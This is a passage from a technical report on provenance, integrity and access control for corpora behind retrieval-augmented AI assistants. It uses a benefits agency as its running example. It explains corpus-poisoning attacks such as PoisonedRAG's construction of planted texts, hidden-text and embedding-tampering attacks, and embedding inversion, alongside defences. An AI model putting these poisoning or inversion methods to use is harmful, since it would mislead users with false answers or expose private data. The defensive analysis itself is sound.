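One recent specification, *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), does start from documents for AI systems. It proposes a layer beneath retrieval that determines which documents a system may use and in which version. Each document is a text file with a header that gives its author, version, creation time and status, and only documents with the status "published" can normally reach the model. *ContextNest* defines a governed collection as one with six formal properties, and argues that a standard retrieval index provides none of them.

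| Property | What it requires | Why a standard index lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Each version has an author, a creation time and an edit time, and every search result includes them | The index holds embeddings, passage identifiers and text, with no field for an author |
| Version identity | The versions of a document form one numbered sequence, and each access record points to exactly one | Updating a document overwrites its old passages or merely looks for duplicates |
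| Integrity | A check fails if anyone alters the text, author, times or order of versions after publication | A changed passage leaves no detectable sign |
| Deterministic selection | The same query at the same point in the history always returns the same versions | Fast approximate search can depend on the order in which documents entered the index |
| Traceability | Access records identify exactly the versions behind each output | Logging is optional, and passages have no version number |
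| Temporal consistency | The system can rebuild the set of versions that was current at any past checkpoint | The index keeps no snapshots |

The argument is sound for a basic vector database, but Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that operators can add these properties with other software. Many already store some metadata beside each passage. A standard therefore has to name each property it requires, since a vector database does not provide them by itself.

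The provenance property is also limited because it doesn't prove who wrote a document. It requires each version to carry an author's name, and ContextNest's chained hashes are meant to expose later changes to that name. But the specification leaves identity checks to other software, so a system could satisfy all six properties while attributing HS-14 to the wrong person from the start.

The experiments support the design less strongly than the formal argument does. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote outdated versions of six documents and asked 30 questions whose answers differed between the old and current texts. Selecting documents by ContextNest's tags led to correct answers 97% of the time. Keyword search scored 93% when it could find the outdated versions and 90% when it could not. Outdated text led to a confident wrong answer in at least one case, but the gaps in scores amount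 to one or two questions, and keyword search did slightly better with the old versions present. The test therefore gives little evidence that outdated versions lowered accuracy overall. In an earlier run of ten questions on a clean collection, keyword search scored 90% and the tags 80%. The tags did cut the text sent to the model to about a third.

A second experiment measured whether repeating a question returns the same documents. The researchers ran each of 50 questions 20 times on a synthetic collection of 1,060 documents. For 40 of the questions, an embedding index did not return the same set every time. The average overlap between two sets (the number of documents in both divided by the number in either) was 0.611. The researchers caused some of this variation by rebuilding the index in shuffled order after every five repetitions and using a low search-effort setting. Variation this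 large would make it much harder to reconstruct an old answer. Ordinary keyword search returned identical sets every time, so an operator can have repeatable retrieval without ContextNest.

The planned test of whether ContextNest detects tampering had not yet happened. Sulpovar also has a financial interest in PromptOwl, the company that owns the specification. The six properties can still serve as a checklist, but it is too early for a standard to name ContextNest as the way to meet them.

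### Turning a record into a decision

A provenance record offers protection only if software or staff act on it. *Data Provenance*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends trust filters and content scoring so that a retrieval-augmented system uses only vetted documents. The signals it lists for scoring a source are standard measures of retrieval quality, marks of authority such as citation counts and institutional affiliation, and relevance to the topic. For checking individual documents, it lists signatures, hashes, certificates, watermarks, metadata and forensic analysis.

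The checks on documents are more convincing than the scoring signals. Retrieval quality and topical fit measure only relevance, and a forged note can be as relevant as a genuine one. Citation counts may help with scientific papers, but they mean little for a staff note. Institutional affiliation is useful if it comes from a checked signature, but a forger can type "Policy Department" at the top of a page. RAND takes much of this advice from companies' websites and reports no test of whether scoring keeps bad documents out.

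A combined score also hides the reason for a decision. A score of 0.7 might mean an old page by a known author or a recent page by an unknown one. It seems safer to apply yes-or-no conditions first. The assistant could retrieve a benefits rule only if the policy department owns it, the version is current and the signature is valid. A score could then rank the rules that pass.

### Where the record misleads or runs out

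Even a complete record can accompany a false document. If a manager signs a staff note that wrongly gives a limit of ten hours, every check on the signature succeeds. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the metadata since signing and ties it to a particular key, but does not certify that the statements are true. C2PA says the same of its own credentials. The Pravda network could sign all its articles, which would help operators a little because their software could refuse everything signed with the network's key until the network obtained a new one.

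A genuine signature doesn't prove that an image is a photograph, because someone can trick the signing device. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image.

The opposite problem is a true document with no provenance record. The agency may hold a scanned circular from 2004 that is still in force but has no signature or named author. If the admission check required a signature, the assistant would lose a valid rule. C2PA lets someone issue a new credential later for content with an incomplete history, so that trust rests on the new signer. A policy official could do the same for the circular by reading it, confirming that it is in force and signing it. The record should then read "adopted by the policy department on 9 March 2026, original author unknown", so that nobody mistakes the reviewer for the author.

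The open web has no such official, but the operator can record the address and time of retrieval and keep a copy of what the site served. ContextNest specifies a holding area for this purpose, with a default retention of 30 days, but its developers have not built it yet. The copy shows what the assistant received, but the author may still be unknown.

Many records are lost in routine processing. Software that converts a signed PDF to plain text usually drops the embedded signature, and a manager who pastes part of HS-14 into a staff note copies none of its history. An attacker can exploit such gaps. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites earlier research in which attackers stripped the credential from a file and attached a new one with altered assertions. The agency can reduce the risk by storing the record separately, under an identifier that each passage keeps, and by treating the signed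 original as the reference copy. ContextNest goes further and advises against splitting long documents into separate files. It keeps the document whole and gives each section a stable address, so that a retrieved section still belongs to an approved version.

Signatures can also become invalid over time. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA explains that a signature without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, and that the owner can prevent this by adding a time-stamp before then. Claimants may appeal years after a decision, so the agency would benefit from checking signatures when documents enter the corpus and keeping the results.

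A stolen account is the hardest case because the record is complete but shows the wrong person as the author. Suppose an attacker obtains Hale's password and changes the limit to ten hours. The publishing software records Hale as the author, assigns version 9 and signs the page with the department's key. ContextNest explicitly excludes impersonation from the attacks it defends against, but its rule that nobody may approve a version they wrote means the attacker would also need Pryce's account or a careless approval from Pryce. The rule applies only if the operator switches on governed mode. By default, the software approves new documents automatically.

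After the agency discovers the theft, a good record lets staff list every document that Hale's account changed since the password leaked, and every passage derived from those documents. They can also revoke the key, which means declaring it no longer valid. If the department signs everything with one key, revoking it casts doubt on all its rules, so giving each editor a separate key makes recovery easier.

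Revocation works only if the checking software looks for it, and C2PA makes that check optional. Nikon revoked the certificate behind the AI-generated image in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that, months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA has a conformance programme for such products, but the researchers say it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and sets no security requirements for checking tools.

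Recovery also depends on reliable signing times, since only the rules that Hale signed before the theft should stay valid. In C2PA's design, the time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp, so the researchers were able to replace a stamp without the checking tools detecting the change. They recommend binding the time securely to the content, which an agency that writes its own format could do from the start.

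### What a requirement could demand

A standard could start with the entries that software can fill in automatically. Each retrievable passage should have a record of its source owner, document version, publication date and location in the original. Even an operator with 100,000 pages could generate these records automatically for pages from its own publishing system. Missing entries should be marked "unknown", because staff may assume that a blank field means there is no problem. The requirement should apply to the document store as well as the index, since an agent that opens files directly doesn't read the index's records.

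The standard could set further requirements for each class of source. For official rules, it could require a signature from the source owner, approval by a second person, and a check of both the signature and its revocation status before a new version enters the corpus. For the legal database, the agency could require signed deliveries and version numbers in its contract with the publisher. For e-mail and web pages, the standard can realistically require only the apparent sender or address, the time of receipt and a stored copy, and it should keep the document in its low class even if the record looks in order. Because C2PA is still under repair and the OASIS text is still a draft, the standard should specify the entries and checks and let the operator choose the file format.

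Provenance requirements cannot guarantee that a document is true or that its named author wrote it. They also cannot make the policy department the right authority on a question that a tribunal has since decided differently. If HS-14 contains the wrong limit, someone who knows the rules has to notice the error. That person can then use the record to find which editor to contact and which passages to withdraw.

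## How integrity is protected and where protection fails

A corpus loses its integrity when someone adds, changes or removes a document without authority. The forged staff note with a limit of ten hours is an addition, and turning "eighteen" into "ten" in rule HS-14 would be a change. If someone deleted a circular that exempts carers from the limit, the assistant would wrongly tell carers that their supplement stops. Deletion is easy to overlook because every document left in the corpus is still genuine.

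Most of the research is about additions, which outsiders can often make without breaking in.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker can often control the answer to a question by adding a few texts to the corpus. For each target question, they added five short texts to each of three corpora, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions respectively. With seven other models, including GPT-4, it did so 88% to 98% of the time. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and many later researchers have tested their defences against its attack.

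A planted text has to meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it, so its embedding has to be close to that of the question. It must also lead the model to the wanted answer, which the researchers tested by giving the model that text alone. These aims can conflict, since a copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts:

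$$P = S \oplus I$$

Here *S* is the part that gets the text retrieved, *I* is the part that makes the false claim, and ⊕ joins them. In the simplest version, *S* is the question itself. GPT-4 wrote *I* when asked for about 30 words that would support the wrong answer, such as a short news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. It needed about two attempts on average. An attacker could do the same to the benefits agency by writing a caseworker's likely question at the top of a note and adding "Since March, the supplement stops at ten hours a week." The attacker would not need to see the corpus, the search software or the model.

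On the 2.7-million-text corpus, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with the question alone, 69% with the false claim alone, and 97% with both.

Simple defences did little. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success on that corpus from 97% to 87%. A filter for unnatural writing could not separate the planted texts from genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written them in normal prose. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, since each planted text was worded differently. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead of five, the attack still succeeded on 41% to 43% of the questions in one set. In the simplest version of the attack, the system retrieved planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and no answer changed, so staff testing the assistant with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

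The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Zou and colleagues assumed that the texts would get into the corpus, knew the exact wording of each question, and used questions with short factual answers. The attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 72% against an agent that could search several times. The models tested are also several generations old.

### What later attacks and defences found

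*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The test with 50 texts does not settle this, because although the five planted texts were only a tenth of what the model received, fewer than five of the others may have contained the correct answer. If the argument is right, it is bad news for the agency, because the limit on working hours may appear in only one official document.

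Some later attacks need fewer texts or less knowledge of the question. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) lists AuthChain, which uses a single document, and PhantomText, which hides text in ordinary file formats so that people do not see it but conversion software extracts it. Xu and colleagues describe attacks on whole families of questions whose wording the attacker cannot know in advance. By their count, 31 of 64 attack papers cover attacks on unknown future questions or records, but only two of 56 defence papers cover protection against them.

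The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested poisoning on the British government's guidance on building regulations and reported a much lower success rate than PoisonedRAG. With five planted texts for each of 150 questions, the attack succeeded on 22%, but the scoring was stricter. An answer counted only if it contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's. The wrong answers sounded no less certain than the right ones, so a caseworker could not have identified them by tone. The thesis also tested forged notices of amendments to the rules, and all 18 answers repeated them.

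Many defences try to remove bad passages after the search but before the model reads them. *GuardRAG* (2026) tests such a filter with six models, including GPT-5, and reports both how much poisoned text it catches and how many genuine documents it wrongly removes. Xu and colleagues point out that many filters look for text that seems out of place, but recent attackers write fluent text that fits the corpus.

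Refusals can also make a defence look better than it is, because an assistant that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. One part of He's defence checked each answer against the passages it cited. Every configuration with this check kept attack success low by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on a clean corpus fell by up to 74 percentage points. A standard that sets a maximum attack success rate should therefore also require operators to report refusals and accuracy on a clean corpus.

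### Write permissions

An operator can prevent many attacks by limiting who can write to the corpus. At the agency, only the policy department's editors need to change the official rules. The assistant should have read-only access to them, because a planted instruction could otherwise make it alter its own sources.

The index needs the same protection as the documents. The system searches embeddings rather than words, so someone who can alter the embeddings can change which passage comes first without changing any document. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) demonstrated this on a compressed index of 57,638 documents. The embeddings were altered slightly enough to pass an audit that compared stored embeddings with recomputed ones, and the attacker's document then came first for 25% of the targeted questions. In a separate test on a small computer running its own language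 model, a similar attack reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%.

The problem can arise when a supplier delivers text and embeddings together, as the publisher of the agency's legal database might. The supplier's signature shows that both came from the supplier, but not that the embeddings represent the text. Comparing the supplied embeddings exactly with recomputed ones is difficult because the same embedding model can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware. For compressed indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis have the checking software replace the supplied values with its own. Most operators would find it simpler to compute all embeddings themselves from approved text and let only the indexing software write to the index.

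Write permissions do not help against a dishonest editor or a stolen account, since both have permission.

### Admission checks

An admission check can cover a document's form, origin and content. Patil has published two quite different texts under the title *RAGShield*, and version 1, from April 2026, tests all three kinds of check. Its software first strips out invisible characters and hidden layers, and rejects the document if this removes more than 20% of it. Otherwise, it verifies the signature and then compares the document's embedding with those of documents already in the corpus.

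Patil tested this on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. With no defence, attacks by outsiders, attacks with forged signatures and attacks with hidden text succeeded on 8% to 13% of the questions. The checks on form and origin stopped all of these but had no effect on attacks by insiders with valid signatures, which still succeeded on 8% of questions, or 11% when the insider knew how the defence worked. Adding the comparison with existing documents reduced every success rate to zero.

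The zero success rate for attacks is encouraging, but it comes from a small test with simulated signatures and an initially clean corpus. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the existing documents were false, and 12.9% of the time when 10% were false. Operators should therefore review existing documents before switching on such a check.

Patil also proposes a formula for attackers who cannot forge signatures:

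$$\text{attack success with checks}\;\le\;(1-p)\times\text{attack success without checks}$$

Here *p* is the share of documents with a valid signature. The risk does not seem to fall in proportion to *p*. If 99% of the agency's documents were signed, the formula would put the remaining risk at one hundredth of the original, but an attacker could use any route by which the system still accepts unsigned documents, and the attack in PoisonedRAG needed only five texts among 2.7 million. A standard should therefore require a check on every route into the corpus rather than only a target percentage of signed documents.

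Software can verify a document's signature, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether its content is correct. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes an earlier system, D-RAG, in which subject experts validate material before it enters the database. The agency could do this for a few hundred official rules but not for every incoming e-mail, so e-mails would have to stay in their low class, with limits on what they can trigger.

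### Second-person approval

Two-person rules, such as the one that has Pryce approve Hale's edits to HS-14, often apply mainly to changes to existing text. The signed update packages that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe require several editors to sign any change to an existing passage, but only one key to add new passages.

Another of Patil's tests shows why changes need this protection. In it, an insider replaced 20 of the 500 documents in version 1's corpus with copies that had one number changed, such as 1788 to 1789. The attack succeeded on 17.5% of the questions. The software detected none of the replacements because it compared only new documents with the rest of the corpus. Patil recommends a new approval for every modification, stored hashes, and regular comparisons with the original source.

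Additions can do as much harm as changes. Someone who cannot alter HS-14 could add a new page headed "HS-14: correction" that gives a limit of ten hours, and the PoisonedRAG attack only adds text. The agency should therefore require a second person's approval to add, change or delete anything in its official rules.

This protection depends on how carefully Pryce reads. She is more likely to notice a changed limit if the software highlights "eighteen" and "ten" than if it shows her the whole page again. The approval also has to apply to the exact text she read. If the software records only that she approved HS-14, Hale could edit the page afterwards and publish something different. Recording the hash of the approved text prevents this.

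Two-person approval for every staff note would probably slow the managers down so much that they would go back to sending advice by e-mail. The agency could limit the requirement to notes that state an amount, a limit or a deadline.

### A signed list of hashes

A manifest is a list of every approved document with its version number and hash. The policy department signs the manifest, and software regularly compares it with the files in the corpus. This comparison can detect a missing document, which signatures on individual documents cannot do.

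| What happened | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|
| Someone added a forged note | A file with no entry |
| Someone changed "eighteen" to "ten" in HS-14 | A file whose hash does not match its entry |
| Someone deleted the circular about carers | An entry with no file |
| Someone restored last year's files together with last year's signed manifest | A manifest with a lower version number than the last one accepted |
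| The department approved a wrong limit | Nothing |

The manifest can detect changes that are almost invisible to the search software. If someone changes "The standard deduction for a single taxpayer is $15,000" to read "$15,500", only one character is different. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and changing one character flips about half of them on average. The new hash therefore looks nothing like the old one, and any difference between the two is enough to reveal the change.

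The embedding hardly moves. Researchers usually compare two embeddings *u* and *v* by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The later text of *RAGShield* measures 174 pairs of original and altered passages. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 gave a similarity of 0.9997, an angle of about 1.4 degrees. In another pair, a change of $50,000 gave 0.9998, so a far larger error moved the embedding slightly less. Patil explains this by saying that an embedding mainly represents the topic, which a different figure leaves unchanged. The system will therefore retrieve the altered passage about as readily as the original, and a filter based on embeddings is unlikely to detect the change.

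Version 1 claimed the opposite, that its comparison of embeddings catches subtle changes, and gave this same alteration as an example. The later text is more convincing because it measures the effect directly.

The thesis by He describes a practical test of a manifest listing the official building documents and their hashes. The system filtered out retrieved passages from any document not in the manifest, without checking what the documents said. In the main configuration, this caused no measurable loss of accuracy on a clean corpus, but in one variant accuracy fell by 32 percentage points.

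Some text got around the filter through the system's knowledge graph, which held short descriptions of the things mentioned in the documents and the relations between them. These descriptions did not record which document they came from. In tests that left a genuine amendment out of the manifest, the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text reached the model the same way. Everything that software derives from a document, including summaries, graph descriptions and notes in memory, therefore needs to carry the document's identifier. Applying the manifest before indexing, as the thesis recommends, would be safer still, because nothing would be derived from an unapproved document.

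A manifest excludes a genuine amendment that nobody has registered, just as it excludes a forgery. In the same test, the system kept answering correctly only because the filter let unregistered documents through. If the agency tightened the filter, it would have to register each new rule before the rule took effect.

For a large corpus, an operator can condense the manifest into one value with a Merkle tree, which hashes the documents' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. For four documents, the final value is:

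$$R=H\big(\,H(h_1\Vert h_2)\,\Vert\,H(h_3\Vert h_4)\,\big),\qquad h_i=H(d_i)$$

The symbol ‖ means joining two hashes. A signature on *R* covers every document, and checking one document in a corpus of 100,000 takes only about 17 further hashes. *TrustRAG* describes VeriRAG, a system that works from a signed snapshot of this kind and treats trustworthiness as a matter of provenance.

A hash, like a signature, cannot show that a document is true, because software computes it from the text alone. If Hale types "ten" by mistake and Pryce approves the page, the manifest records the hash of the wrong rule, and every later comparison shows only that the rule has not changed. Even a correction would set off the alarm if it were unauthorised. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with something outside the document.

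### Comparison across sources

The later text of *RAGShield* describes software that makes this comparison for numbers. It extracts each figure and what it refers to, such as "standard deduction, single taxpayer", and looks it up in a register of the same figure from several sources. If the figures disagree, it replaces the passage with one from the most trusted source that gives the majority's value. It also keeps a calendar of when official figures normally change, and alerts staff to a change at any other time.

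Patil tested the software on 2,742 passages from the US tax authority, with 430 alterations. It caught all of them, while defences based on embeddings missed 82%. However, every altered figure appeared in at least two passages, so the software always had something to compare it with. If only HS-14 gives the limit for the housing supplement, the software has no second figure to check it against.

Three of seven methods of disguising a number worked every time: writing it in words, expressing it as a percentage of last year's figure, and shortening it to a form such as "$15.5K". An editor with no intent to deceive might use the first method in a document like HS-14, by writing "eighteen hours".

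Several sources that agree may all have copied the same original. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that groups near-identical passages from different websites and counts each group as one source. A high-stakes claim then fails the check if its only support is a wire story that many sites reprinted. Without such a rule, sites in the Pravda network could be counted as independent confirmation of one another's claims. The agency has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because staff notes that repeat the limit from HS-14 are not independent evidence that HS-14 is right.

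A majority can also be out of date. On the day the limit rises from sixteen hours to eighteen, perhaps thirty staff notes still list the old limit, and only the new rule lists the correct one. Software that followed the majority would replace the new rule with the old one. Patil's calendar would help only if the change came on a predictable date, and benefit rules do not always change on schedule. When sources disagree about an official rule, the software should alert the source owner and leave the text unchanged until a person has looked at it.

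### A rule that no single document decides

On the open web, there is usually no source owner to alert. One alternative is to design the system so that one bad passage cannot determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, so a bad passage can corrupt only its own answer, and software then combines the answers.

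For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Suppose that an attacker controls up to *k′* of the retrieved passages, and that among the answers from the genuine passages the leading one has *n*₁ votes and the next has *n*₂. The result is certain to stand if

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

If one of ten passages is planted, the nine genuine ones might give five votes for "the supplement continues" and three for "it stops", with one undecided. The attacker can add only one vote, which is too few to overcome the lead of two, so the answer stands whatever the planted passage contains. If the genuine votes were four to three, the attacker could force a tie.

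Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest." One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords and has the model write the final answer from only the frequent ones. Each keyword counts at most once per passage, so repeating it within a planted passage does not raise its count.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with Google search results and two small, now outdated models. With one bad passage in ten, they could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, whereas an ordinary system can guarantee none. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, which makes it much stronger than a good result against a particular attack. In tests, actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with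 up to 97% for short answers without the defence. With no attack, the defence barely reduced accuracy in most of the question-answering tests, but each answer took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

RobustRAG's guarantee weakens as the number of bad passages grows, and disappears when they make up five of the ten retrieved passages. PoisonedRAG plants five texts for each question, and in its tests the system usually retrieved nearly all of them. RobustRAG is therefore useful where something else, such as a well-run search engine, keeps most bad pages out of the results.

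Xiang and colleagues did not test the method on questions that require combining several passages, as questions about benefits rules often do. If one passage gives the limit and another excludes claimants under 25, a model that reads only the first will vote for paying a claimant of 23, and the exclusion may be outvoted.

A more basic problem is that voting doesn't suit official rules, where one document is supposed to decide. If HS-14 is the only genuine source for the limit, a single forged note gets as many votes as it does, so there is no majority to protect. Voting makes sense for the open web, where many independent publishers may report the same fact. For HS-14, the agency would do better to rely on approval and the manifest, and to let the official rule override anything that contradicts it.

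### Requirements when most of the research is on attacks

Xu and colleagues found far more research on attacking corpora than on protecting them. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 cover attacks that begin by poisoning the corpus. Of the 56 defence papers, only four focus mainly on protecting the corpus's integrity. Two of those describe ways to trace a bad answer to the documents that caused it. The other two present D-RAG and a method for attaching proof of origin to the evidence behind an answer.

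The survey probably overstates the gap somewhat. It assigns each paper to one main category, so a defence with some corpus protection may be counted under another category, as *RAGShield* is. It also stops at 30 April 2026 and misses the work on manifests and signed embeddings published in November. Researchers may also see little reason to write a new paper about applying old techniques such as write permissions, approvals and hashes to a corpus.

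Old techniques such as access control, hashing and signing are still the best candidates for mandatory requirements. A changed file fails a hash comparison however cleverly the attacker wrote it, so the result does not depend on tests with older models. A standard could require operators to restrict write access to the documents and the index, and to check every route into the corpus. For official rules, it could also require them to bind each approval to a hash and keep a signed manifest.

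A standard needs more flexible wording for filters, cross-source comparison and voting, because the evidence comes from small tests that researchers scored in different ways. Xu and colleagues add that few defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, with RobustRAG and *RAGShield* among the exceptions. Requiring a particular method or a maximum rate of attack success would be premature. A standard could instead require each operator to test its own system with planted additions, changes and deletions, and to give the testers full details of the defence.

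## Access rights, upkeep and deletion

A genuine, unaltered document can still cause harm if the wrong person receives its contents or if it should no longer be in use. Most of these failures happen without an attacker, because the index is a copy and changes to the original do not automatically reach it.

### How an index loses permissions

Suppose the agency's fraud team keeps notes on open investigations in a folder that only its members can open. The file server checks a list of permitted users whenever someone tries to open a file. The indexing software has to read every folder, so the agency gives it an account that can open everything. The software copies the text into passages and computes their embeddings, but it doesn't copy the list of permitted users. When a caseworker from another team asks why a claimant's payment is late, the best match may be a note about an investigation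 into that claimant, and nothing in the index keeps that note out of the answer.

Before the agency had the assistant, a caseworker would have needed to know that the folder existed and get past the file server's permissions to read it. Now an innocent question to the assistant can reveal what the folder contains. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, warns that similarity search can bring up sensitive material that ordinary applications would have hidden. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) named access rights and keeping projects' data separate among their significant challenges.

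### Filtering and separate indexes

The agency can copy the permissions along with the text by labelling each passage with the groups that may read the original. If *G(u)* is the set of groups to which user *u* belongs, and *A(z)* is the set of groups that may read passage *z*, the system should search only

$$Z_u=\{\,z : G(u)\cap A(z)\neq\varnothing\,\}$$

Access filtering returns only the passages whose label includes at least one of the user's groups. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes this method and its main alternative, a separate index for each set of rights.

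A filter works best before or during the search. If the software first picks the best five passages and then removes four that the caseworker is not allowed to read, the model has to answer from one. Restricted text has also left the database by then, and a mistake in the remaining software could pass it on. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences for retrieval-augmented systems, cites an experiment in which searching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. It also cites experiments in which a check inside the database stopped all leakage between customers. These figures support the early check less strongly than the reasoning above does, because in one of the successful experiments only 0.2% of queries leaked to begin with.

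Separate indexes protect better against programming errors. A search of the public index cannot return a fraud note, even if someone forgets to switch on a filter, because the index does not contain the note. But a document that three teams may read has to be in three indexes, so the agency has three copies to update and delete. With dozens of teams and overlapping rights, this soon becomes unmanageable. The agency could keep one index for its public assistant and another for its staff, and filter the staff index by group.

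Filtering depends on correct labels. Liu and colleagues cite a defence that became vulnerable again when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. A standard should therefore require the system to withhold any passage that has no label.

Letting a language model decide who may read what would be unwise. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this and reported 85% accuracy in enforcing access rules. Liu and colleagues note that it scored 0.89 on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with agents that query company databases, recommends enforcing permissions outside the model and before the query runs. The check should also come before the assistant offers a choice of matches. If a caseworker types "Marsh" and the assistant asks which of three people called Marsh she means, it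 has already revealed who has a file.

If an agent opens folders directly through the caseworker's own account, the file server applies its usual checks and the agent needs no copied labels. Giving the agent the indexing software's account is dangerous because that account can open every folder.

Permissions on single documents do not prevent every leak. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model can combine harmless fragments into something sensitive. A caseworker allowed to read both the fraud team's diary and a list of case numbers might learn from the assistant which claimants are under investigation. Filtering answers is a poor substitute for keeping restricted text away from the model. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that blocked passages copied from protected sources. It eliminated copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could ask three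 questions, adapting each follow-up to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using the model Qwen3-8B.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Controls on searching do not help if someone steals the index. Most indexes store the passages as ordinary text, which a thief can read. Some operators keep only the embeddings, assuming that nobody can turn these lists of numbers back into words.

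Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a method called vec2text can recover text from a stolen embedding. One model guesses the text, and the software compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one. A second model uses the difference to revise the guess. After several rounds, the guess may match the original word for word. In its best setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026).

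Elaasar and Lopes adapted the method to newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one short sentence. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The figures for Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%. These rates are lower than those from 2023, but the texts and settings were different, so the drop does not show that newer embeddings are safer. In their own comparison, Elaasar and Lopes recovered less from an older open model than from either commercial one.

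The attack on OpenAI's embeddings required about 62 hours of training on five graphics cards, which a determined thief could manage. Later methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a few leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked pairs of text and embedding. For both, the attacker must be able to send text to the embedding model that the victim used. If the agency uses a supplier's public service, anyone with an account can do this.

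A 300-token passage is probably harder to recover in full than a short sentence, but a thief may only want a name. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado et al., 2026) reports recovering 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. The method initially recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. After the researchers adapted it to clinical text, its output overlapped noticeably with the originals, so an early failure does not show that the data is safe.

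Adding random noise to the embeddings offers little protection and makes search much worse. With the mildest noise that Chakraborttii and colleagues tested, searches found only 55.8% of the right results, and the reconstructed text still partly overlapped with the original. A standard should instead require encryption of the stored index and restrict access to it as tightly as to the most sensitive document it contains.

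### Owners, review dates and the version in force

A user with the correct access rights may still receive a document that nobody has looked at for years. *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Müller, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with 16 practitioners at two of the world's largest IT service companies. All of them built retrieval-augmented systems or helped customers build them. The abstract refers to 15 dimensions of data quality, but the findings set out 26 challenges under ten headings.

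| Step | Headings | Challenges | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Intrinsic, contextual, representational, accessibility, accountability | Objectivity, accuracy; uniqueness, coverage, timeliness and versioning, relevance; domain knowledge, consistency; integration, accessibility; ownership, compliance | Nobody is responsible for a note from 2019 |
| Transforming data | Semantic integration | Mixed formats, splitting, relationships, usefulness | A rule loses its exception |
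| Prompt and search | Interpretability, provenance | Recognising intent, selecting context; integration, precision, traceability, security | The search returns last year's limit |
| Generating the answer | Conversational style, credibility | Format, coherence; correctness, completeness | The answer omits claimants under 25 |

The first step accounted for 73 of the coded problems, and the later steps for 15 to 24 each. Müller and colleagues conclude that organisations should check quality early, before errors spread. That seems sensible, but the count shows how many different problems people mentioned, not how often each occurs or how much damage it does. The researchers acknowledge this limit and their narrow choice of companies.

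Their most useful addition for a standard is accountability, which the older framework they build on does not treat as a separate quality. When nobody clearly owns the data, oversight lapses and corrections come late. Indexing makes this worse because the person responsible for a document can no longer see which answers it influences. Participants also reported that outdated text could remain in a vector database after someone had updated the source. RealKM (2026) summarises separate research by Friedrich and colleagues, who likewise link formal quality assurance and defined metadata to more successful systems.

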